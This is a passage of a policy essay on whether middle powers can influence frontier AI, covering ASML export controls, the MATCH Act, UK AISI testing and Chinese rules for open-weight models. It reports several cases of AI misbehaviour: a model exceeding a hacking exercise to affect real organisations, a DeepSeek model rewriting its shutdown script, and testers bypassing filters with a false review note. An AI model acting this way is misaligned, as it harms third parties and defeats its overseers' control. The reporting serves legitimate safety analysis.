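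A factory can make finer circuits with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times. Chinese engineers have made Huawei's Ascend AI processors this way, as IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) explains. But the method costs more and produces more faulty chips, so a company that wants to make the best chips in large numbers at a competitive price still needs EUV.

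ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is hard to break. To produce EUV light, a laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000°C. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine directs it through a vacuum using mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes. Canon has spent years trying to stamp circuits onto wafers instead, but the stamps wear out. In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built an EUV prototype, which ORF Middle East, a think tank, describes as not yet commercially viable. ASML's position in DUV immersion machines is slightly weaker because it has one competitor, Nikon.

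### How American pressure produced Dutch controls

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, withheld the licence for the first sale at the last minute. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy, and more than 300 of these are now thought to be running in Chinese factories.

The United States then tried to restrict those machines too. In October 2022 it controlled exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to adopt similar controls. President Biden raised the subject with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and later that month the two governments reached an agreement that they never published. Japan reached a similar understanding with Washington, and from July 2023 it required export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment.

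The Dutch rule followed in June 2023. It sorted DUV machines partly by overlay, which measures how precisely a machine lines up a new pattern with the one beneath it. Overlay is a sensible test because a factory that exposes one layer several times must align each exposure accurately. The Dutch required a licence for machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which covered ASML's three most advanced DUV models.

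In October 2023 the United States went further and claimed authority over less precise machines, with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres, if they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. American export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but for these machines the US set the permitted share at zero. In September 2024 the Dutch adopted the policy the United States wanted by extending their own rule to 2.4 nanometres. The American rule then no longer applied, and the Dutch regained control of the licences.

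American pressure almost certainly caused these changes, or at least their timing. The former officials Dylan interviewed from both governments generally agreed that the Dutch would not have acted on their own when they did. One American said that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to".

The slow pace gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up on machines. ASML kept shipping under Dutch licences for months after the rule was published, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The US government complained, and in January 2024 the Dutch revoked licences for two of the best DUV models. Chinese chipmakers can still use the machines they bought before then.

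The controls have probably left Chinese developers with fewer and worse domestic chips than they would otherwise have. Like the American chip controls, they have not given anyone a reason to test models more carefully.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* sets out the main provisions. The bill would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to all of China. Existing rules mostly target particular buyers, and the sponsors say Chinese companies evade them through front companies and subsidiaries. The bill would also cut off equipment, servicing and technical help to every factory run by five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC.

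Allies that supply chipmaking tools, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, would have 150 days to match these limits. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to use the foreign direct product rule to apply American controls to their machines.

Lawmakers have changed the text several times. They removed a blanket ban on one type of etching tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. In June a congressman from Washington state offered a version for the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) would have given allies 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension, and would have expired after five years. It would have allowed the United States to drop its controls on an ally that adopted equivalent ones, but required the United States to restore them if the ally weakened its rules, including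 through how it issued licences. That requirement is understandable after the shipments of 2023.

By early December, Faisal reports, the version for the defence bill had a 150-day deadline, but negotiators had replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that it get American permission first.

Servicing may matter more than new sales. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). But without ASML's maintenance, the share of Chinese factories' chips that are usable would fall within 12 to 18 months.

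### The European objections

By late June, Dutch ministers had already visited Washington twice in a short period (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). They mainly object to American law controlling what a Dutch company may export. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The government would rather decide on licences case by case.

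At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state news agency's summary of a Politico report, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also insisted that there was "no leakage" under Europe's own controls, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress days later, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect.

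ASML earned about a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025 from China, and it expects China to provide about a fifth in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15%. He also argued that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster.

John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor who chairs the House committee on China, thinks China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. Both men expect China to try to replace ASML, but they disagree about whether selling it machines slows that effort. The history of EUV partly supports Moolenaar, since six years without the machines left China with a prototype and no commercial product. DUV may be different, because the technology is older and Chinese engineers have hundreds of machines to take apart and copy.

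Tim Scott's support on 3 December had seemed to clear the way for the bill. But on 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considered the bill too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington for two days of talks, hoping to block the bill.

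### Could The Hague put pressure on American developers?

Suppose the Dutch government announced that ASML could export EUV machines only if frontier developers let outside experts test their unreleased models. ASML sells to chip manufacturers such as TSMC, which are several steps up the supply chain from OpenAI or any other developer. The Dutch would have to persuade TSMC to pass the condition on to its customers, and those customers to pass it on to theirs.

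The alternative would be to block exports of the machines and hope that everyone affected blamed the developers. But the machines that print AI processors also print chips for phones and laptops, and a developer that refused the tests would suffer no more than one that had agreed to them. Dutch export controls exist for security reasons, so using them to regulate testing in San Francisco would probably require a new legal basis.

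The best evidence on whether the Dutch could make such a threat work comes from Dylan's study, a preview of a forthcoming paper. Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses the negotiations of 2022–24 to test whether chokepoints give middle powers leverage, meaning the ability to change or constrain a leading power's decisions. ASML should be a favourable case because its product is so hard to replace. If even ASML didn't help the Dutch much, a country with a weaker chokepoint should expect less leverage from it.

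The Dutch appeared to have some leverage. The October 2022 controls hurt American toolmakers, and a senior American official publicly called the controls a "down payment" to show allies that the United States was willing to bear some of the cost. The Dutch also gained months of extra sales before their own controls took full effect.

Dylan looked more closely and found this less significant than it first seemed. The United States would not have adopted the 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed the timetable for the Dutch rule in advance. American officials could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one described it as a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted to cooperate with its allies, and partly because they worried that foreign companies would redesign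 their products to avoid American parts. None of the former American officials gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

The study has some weaknesses. It doesn't give the number of interviewees, and former American officials may prefer to remember themselves as impossible to intimidate. The Dutch also never threatened to stop deliveries, so the interviews show that American officials didn't expect such a threat, not how they would have responded to one. But the Dutch were only trying to soften a request about sales to China. Telling the United States how its own companies should develop AI would be a much bigger demand, so an advocate should probably expect even less leverage than Dylan found.

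The interviewees did credit the Dutch with other strengths: a small group of officials who could handle technical questions, close contact with ASML, and Rutte's personal attention. The argument over the MATCH Act is consistent with their account. The Dutch have lobbied hard, apparently without threatening to withhold machines, and the servicing ban has become a permission requirement. The lobbying may have contributed to that change, though the negotiators could have had other reasons.

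### American parts in a Dutch machine

The threat would be hard to carry out because ASML needs the United States too. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego. Another subsidiary, in San José, develops tools for finding defects, and ASML's largest research base outside Europe is in Connecticut. ASML also builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, which stems from the American research programme it joined in the late 1990s.

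The United States could therefore stop EUV production by refusing to let the light sources leave California. Baumgartner's amendment mentions enforcing the MATCH Act in a similar way, by restricting how foreign toolmakers use essential American components. Stopping production would hurt the United States too, because American companies' suppliers would get no new EUV machines, but ASML would lose its most important product. The United States could also retaliate in finance or defence, where the Netherlands has much less to threaten in return.

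Dylan concludes that a middle power needs three things to have real leverage. It must control something a leading power can't easily replace, cutting off access must hurt the leading power more than the middle power, and the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough. Through ASML, the Netherlands clearly meets only the first condition. On the second, the harm from a halt would quickly spread beyond Veldhoven, because ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. Proposals for allies to pool their chokepoints are partly an attempt to meet the other two conditions.

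### How long a cutoff would take to work

What counts as "long enough" depends on how soon developers would run short of chips after ASML stopped delivering machines. The times below are assumptions, chosen to show how the delays add up.

| Stage after the last machine arrives | Assumed time | Months since the halt |
|---|---|---|
| The chip factory installs and tests the machine | 6 months | 6 |
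| The factory processes its first wafers | 4 months | 10 |
| Another plant packages and tests the chips | 1 month | 11 |
| A data centre installs the finished processors | 2 months | 13 |

For about 13 months, then, developers would receive as many new chips as if nothing had happened. After that the supply wouldn't fall, because the machines already installed would keep working. It would stop growing. ASML makes around 70 EUV machines a year. If chip factories had 350 when the halt began (another assumption), then a year after the effect first appeared they would be missing 70 machines out of an expected 420, and the shortfall would be

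70 ÷ 420 ≈ 17%.

Even this probably overstates the effect on AI. If AI processors use a fifth of EUV capacity, manufacturers could make a quarter more of them by shifting 5% of total capacity away from phones and other products. AI companies would probably pay more for that capacity than phone makers would, so phones might run short first.

ASML could also stop accepting new orders but deliver the machines it had already sold. With a year's worth of orders outstanding, developers wouldn't notice a physical shortage for 25 months. Withdrawing engineers and spare parts would be faster because it would affect machines already in use. The only estimate here is IO+'s 12 to 18 months for Chinese factories, which use older DUV machines, so it is a loose guide to how quickly TSMC's factories would suffer.

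Prices could react within days, because chip buyers would see the shortage coming and start to hoard. This would put some early pressure on governments. But ASML would lose sales immediately, and the Commerce Department could block the light sources as quickly as it sent its June letter to Anthropic. The Netherlands would have to hold out for about a year before any developer ran short.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

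Taiwan could act much faster. In the example above, a halt to TSMC's shipments of finished chips would reach data centres in about two months. TSMC also knows which customer ordered each wafer, so it could hold back AI processors and keep making phone chips. But TSMC's growing factories in Arizona give the US government more direct authority over its production, and Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and for support against China. A Taiwanese government seems very unlikely to risk that support over model testing. TSMC might be more useful as a source of information, since its order books could help officials estimate how many AI chips each designer will have available to sell.

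South Korea's leverage comes from memory chips, and a halt by SK Hynix and Samsung would also affect developers within months. Their American rival Micron would gladly take their customers, but it couldn't replace all their output at once. The Korean companies also run factories in China that need American permission for some equipment. Baumgartner's version of the MATCH Act would have exempted existing factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies, including the Korean ones, from its countrywide ban. Korea has good reason not to endanger concessions like that, and it relies on American troops for its defence.

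Japan's JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo dominate the supply of photoresist, according to ORF Middle East. A chip factory can keep using a lithography machine for years, but it uses photoresist every day and would have to cut production as soon as its stocks ran out. The MATCH Act would also cover Japanese equipment makers such as Tokyo Electron, along with ASML. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its export rules on photoresist and two other chip materials going to South Korea. Korean manufacturers responded by looking for other suppliers and developing their own materials, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

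## Britain and other middle powers: testing access, coalitions and their limits

Britain has no company like ASML whose products it could withhold, so it has tried to influence frontier developers by being useful to them. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many leading models before release, although no law requires developers to allow this. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI, and Britain had no legal way to get them.

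### What the AI Security Institute does

The British government set up AISI within a ministry in November 2023, the month of the first AI safety summit. It is a research body with no power to regulate. Its staff measure what models can do in areas such as hacking and persuasion, and try to get around the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with dangerous requests. They also publish Inspect, free testing software that evaluators in several other countries use. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

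OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all let AISI test their models. Access is voluntary, and a developer can end it at any time. AISI can get more access than a paying customer does. For example, it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with the safeguards against hacking switched off, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. If AISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and ministers, but it can't delay the release.

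### What its tests have changed

AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who don't name any that a developer fixed. Two developers described some fixes in September 2025. Anthropic said that testers from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had got past its filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, a flaw it then patched. The testers also found a way to disguise harmful conversations on almost any topic, which led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards. OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had responded with engineering fixes and better-trained filters.

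Each fix followed a specific report, so these are some of the clearest examples of a government body changing a frontier developer's product. The fixes probably protected customers in every country. But the companies wanted AISI to find these flaws, so the fixes show that its staff are skilled but don't show that Britain has leverage. There is no public case of AISI getting a developer to delay or retrain a model against the company's wishes.

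In 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as they normally did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic investigated what this revealed about the model, but the clearest change was at AISI. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring, and resumed most of its testing about two months later, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

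### Washington's request

Anthropic did not give AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them.

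An official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first and was entitled to do so "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request fitted a wider pattern. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was already choosing which companies could use the two developers' new models.

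AISI could still test a model on general sale, as any customer could. But it lost access to versions without safeguards and to models in the weeks before launch, when a developer can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, counting from Politico's report, but Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 at least 15 days before that report. British lobbying may have helped, but the administration was already softening its position on AI safety. Two days earlier its new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Still, a request from Washington, apparently without any legal order, was enough to stop at least one developer from cooperating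 with an ally's testers.

### Google DeepMind and the missing bill

Google DeepMind gives Britain its best claim to be a home jurisdiction, and AISI has a research agreement with the company. Parliament could require Google DeepMind to test its models or show them to inspectors, and British courts could enforce the requirement against its managers and staff in London.

Google, DeepMind's Californian parent, can decide when to release a Gemini model and provides the computing power to train it. If a British law became too burdensome, Google could move training runs abroad quickly and researchers more slowly. A reader commenting on an essay by Forethought, a research organisation, raised the possibility of the British government taking over DeepMind, since it is still a British-registered company. The government would then own the offices and some contracts, but the researchers could resign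 and Google could cut off access to the chips. Ordinary legislation is a more credible threat, because moving so many specialists would be expensive for Google.

British politicians have mostly tried to influence AI companies by embarrassing them. In August 2025, 60 of them signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul AI summit, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

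In July 2024 the British government said it would seek to place legal requirements on companies developing the most powerful AI models, but it had apparently introduced no such bill by early December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. At the United Nations in September, Burnham committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems. Three weeks later the AI Security Institute, which is helping to write them, said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that ministers were still struggling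 to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

A House of Commons committee has since given advocates more specific demands to make. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British policy, including no legal power to get access to models, no controls on training and internal use, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. The government normally replies to such reports within two months, so a reply should be due by about mid-January.

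A legal right of access would help if a developer lost interest in cooperating. It would help less in a repeat of September, when a company might have to choose between obeying British law and following its own government's wishes. Chinese airlines faced a similar choice over European emissions permits, and Beijing had given them an explicit order. Britain could make access a condition of selling there, but this would work only if developers valued the British market more than good relations with Washington.

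### The call from Finland and Norway

Other middle powers have tried to act together. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered at the UN, Finland and Norway published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers of 18 other countries signed it, including Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya, as did the president of the European Commission. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were not among the original signatories.

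The signatories want companies to conduct "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain levels of ability.

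The signatories call testing mandatory but don't say who would require it or what would happen to a company that refused. They propose only to explore the institution. A body that verified compliance would need access to laboratories and data centres that are mostly in the United States and China, whose governments did not sign.

The number of countries had grown to 26 by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), and to about 30 by early November. A year earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration's new interest in incident reporting doesn't necessarily change that position, since a government can want reports for itself without wanting an international inspector.

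Norway has pressed the EU for concrete results on AI, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). It will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026). On 9 November, Finland joined other governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies in a declaration in Paris, promising to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026). The promise to test largely repeats one that sixteen companies made in Seoul, but sharing warnings would be more useful if it happens.

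### Leicht's case for working on something else

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about AI and middle powers, thinks most of this effort is misdirected. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that middle powers can't steer how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that safety advocates damage their own cause by trying.

Leicht's most persuasive point is that a foreign rule works best while few people are paying attention. Mid-level officials agree on the details, companies set up compliance teams, and by the time politicians notice, the rule is hard to remove. The GDPR benefited from this. AI, by contrast, is now a matter of national prestige, and the American government watches closely for foreign rules that affect American companies. A developer seriously burdened by a European requirement could ask Washington to intervene. Leicht doubts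 that even a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation of American AI companies.

Advocacy in Europe can also backfire, because American opponents can dismiss safety measures as "European-style" and European governments grow wary of advocates who want to use scarce influence on a global cause. Leicht would rather advocates helped their own countries prepare for AI-assisted crime and terrorism, the loss of jobs and tax revenue to American companies, and the conflicts that could follow if some countries get powerful AI much sooner than others. Governments have selfish reasons to pay for this work, and few people who understand advanced AI are doing it.

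The argument is weakest where it infers that middle powers cannot usefully affect AI development because they cannot steer it. AISI's reports led Anthropic and OpenAI to repair their safeguards, which was useful even though it fell far short of steering. Leicht also doubts that the EU's transparency rules add much to California's SB 53. The Hugging Face break-in suggests otherwise, since the EU's rules required a report and California's didn't. National preparation works better against some dangers than others. A country can patch its power grid and stockpile vaccines, but good preparation in Denmark might not help much if a laboratory in California lost control of a very capable system.

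### An agreement to deter superintelligence

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, start from the same weakness but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They propose that middle powers sign a binding agreement to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They argue that if one country built it first, that country could dominate all the others, and that if nobody could control it, everyone might die. On this view, a middle power that relies on an American or Chinese ally is betting its existence on that ally's competence and goodwill.

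Members of the agreement would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance which kinds of research would trigger penalties and what those penalties would be. The penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

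The design addresses the objection that no country would dare to go first. The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so early signatories would risk little. As more countries joined, staying outside would become a greater disadvantage, and eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other. Unlike most treaty proposals, this one doesn't depend on Washington and Beijing being willing to cooperate at the start.

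It does assume that dozens of governments would carry out the threat. By a rough count, the 20 countries that first signed the call from Finland and Norway have about 15% of world GDP but only 6% of the world's population, and they signed only a statement. Adding the rest of the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea would take the group past the GDP threshold, but to reach 20% of the population it would also need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Brazil.

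Leicht credits the proposal with facing up to what stopping the superpowers would require, but thinks this shows that it can't be done. The proposal includes no way to back down, and each member would gain a lot by defecting. A government that quietly dropped out could keep its American security guarantee and buy the AI services that the remaining members had given up. Leicht also expects Americans to be offended if they learn that safety groups want foreign governments to coerce their country. The proposal acknowledges that timing is critical, because a superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence might put up with any embargo. The agreement would therefore have to be in place before most governments believed they needed it.

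### Pooling chokepoints for access

Some writers want middle powers to combine their chokepoints for a more modest goal, guaranteed access to frontier models. Leicht estimated that a group of allies could build their own frontier developer for about $500 billion. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that they try bargaining first. The Netherlands would bring ASML, South Korea its memory chips, Japan its chipmaking equipment, Canada and Norway their energy, Germany its industrial data, and Britain its researchers and security expertise.

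These assets already exist, so the attempt would cost little compared with $500 billion. If it failed, the governments would have learned whether they could stay together before spending the money. A group could also withstand American retaliation better than the Dutch alone.

But the United States could make separate deals with individual members, a risk noted in the proposal. It might offer the Dutch a milder MATCH Act, or South Korea a permanent exemption for its chip factories in China. The first country to accept would get the best terms, and the pool would be worth less to the remaining members. Japan, South Korea and Britain would all be essential, but none was an original signatory of the much milder September call.

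Forethought's essay proposes a stronger bargaining position. Middle powers would build data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access, and would be prepared to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States cut them off. The essay argues that the United States has a lot to lose because it needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China. It admits that turning to China is far outside what governments currently consider. Doing so would also mean reversing years of Dutch and Japanese export controls, and the United States might retaliate long before any equipment reached China.

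None of these bargains would necessarily make AI safer, because guaranteed access to a dangerous model doesn't make the model less dangerous. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, describes four strategies that wouldn't necessarily make AI safer either: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or using AI from several sources. An advocacy group that supports such a coalition would have to get a safety demand onto the coalition's list of demands, such as pre-release access for every member's testers. Washington might not find that hard to grant, since it restored AISI's access within weeks without anyone threatening chip supplies.

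### Fable 5 as a test

The June order against Anthropic gives some idea of how these plans would work under pressure. Its last few days came closest to showing what happens when Washington shuts out its allies, because selected American organisations had Mythos 5 back while allied governments and companies were still waiting. For most of the 18 days, Americans had lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 too.

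The episode mostly supports Leicht's claim about power. Talks between Anthropic and the US government settled the matter, and no ally appears to have had a say in what the company changed. But it also shows a problem with the advice to work on deployment. A country that defends its hospitals and banks with an American model can suddenly lose that defence, so resilience has to include a substitute. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were as good at hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models are therefore a usable fallback, though the two AISI tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are both Chinese.

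Forethought's data centre bargain looks weaker after June. It relies on developers to defend their foreign customers because they want the revenue. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep those customers, but it cut them off within hours because it had to obey its own government.

Joint retaliation through supply chokepoints would have taken effect too late. Even a halt to TSMC's chip shipments would take about two months to affect data centres, and the controls lasted 18 days. A coalition could have influenced the order only if American officials had expected retaliation before they sent the letter. They had no reason to expect it, because no such coalition existed.

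Supporters of a deterrence agreement see the June order as evidence that middle powers can't count on an ally to share its best models. But the agreement would require its members to choose a larger loss of access themselves, giving up American AI services for perhaps years, and their own businesses would be the first to press governments to restore access. The June order cut off foreign customers but did not prevent Anthropic from training its next model. The agreement's import restrictions would likewise leave development unaffected unless the lost revenue was large enough to slow the developers down.

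## China: developers under Beijing's rules

Any international limit on frontier AI would have to cover Chinese developers too. The US restricts which chips these companies can buy, but the Chinese government has much more say over how they train and release their models.

### Models that anyone can download

China's strongest public models come from companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 attracted attention for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Moonshot followed in July with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that by August only two Claude models ranked above Kimi K3 on the Vals Index, a ranking of language models.

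Most of these models are open-weight, which weakens every market access rule. The EU's AI Act covers models that companies give away, and the European Commission could in principle order Moonshot to withdraw K3. Moonshot could then delete its own copy and stop serving European customers, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. The order would probably deter law-abiding users such as banks, but not criminals.

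Hardware is a smaller obstacle than it seems. If each parameter takes up half a byte, a common form of compression, K3 needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs about

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 10 chips.

Ten chips would cost $400,000, assuming a price of $40,000 each. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026). But a hacker can rent ten chips for an afternoon. Governments could still require cloud companies to check who is renting them.

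People who download a model also don't get the filters that its developer runs on its own servers. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without those filters and 12% with them. Safeguards inside the model are more durable, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that others can retrain an open model to get around them.

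Open weights therefore make the period before release unusually important. A downloadable model is also almost entirely non-divisible, because everyone gets the same file. Any conditions Beijing sets before a Chinese company releases a model therefore affect users everywhere.

### Political content and severe risks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* describes them as China's first regulation specific to these services. Before launching a public service that could influence opinion, a company must assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, the company waits for the CAC to accept the registration before launching. The Measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland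 China, so they don't cover laboratory experiments.

Newer rules, apparently those for AI companions, require another assessment when a service changes substantially or reaches one million registered users, according to the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The CAC has punished the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking labelling rules (Mills 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). In July 2026, the CAC announced the removal of 14,000 illegal AI-generated products (Sun 2026, *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation*).

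The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new clause that commits the state to support AI research and to improve ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The clause gives regulators a firmer basis for future rules, but it doesn't specify any dangerous capabilities that developers must test for.

Much of this system is about political and social control. The national standard for the security assessment lists 31 risks, beginning with incitement to subvert state power. A model could pass the assessment even if it were very good at breaking into computers.

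The political rules do show how much leverage Beijing has. Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. The US standards agency, NIST, compares models on a "CCP alignment score", named after the Chinese Communist Party. Developers have thus changed their training to suit their government, and this affects people who download the models in Brazil or Germany. But retraining can undo these changes. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove the censorship, and others could remove a safeguard against weapons in a similar way.

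Beijing has done less about severe risks, though its interest is growing. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for better measures against loss of control over AI. In September, the regulator brought up loss of control and biological risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out the same month, and Mills says it extends to AI agents and open-source models. Earlier versions were guidance and carried no penalties of their own.

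Webster is sure that the government could stop companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not consider K3 or its predecessors an unacceptable risk. Officials also had reasons to welcome these releases, because open models win foreign users and put pressure on expensive American competitors. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open models are a hedge against American chip controls, and says Beijing may introduce different rules for different levels of risk.

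There are signs of this already. In July the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. Since then, companies have had to register before exporting them, although the proposal exempts technology that is already open-source (China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026).

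A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). If this is right, officials have begun to treat posting new weights as needing clearance.

### Moonshot's missing hacking data

On 23 October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of K3, and said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), the company cut this material from both the training text and the practice exercises while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want one of its freely downloadable models to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further.

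The company measured the effect with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. K3 had managed only 33.3%. The cuts therefore cancelled

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

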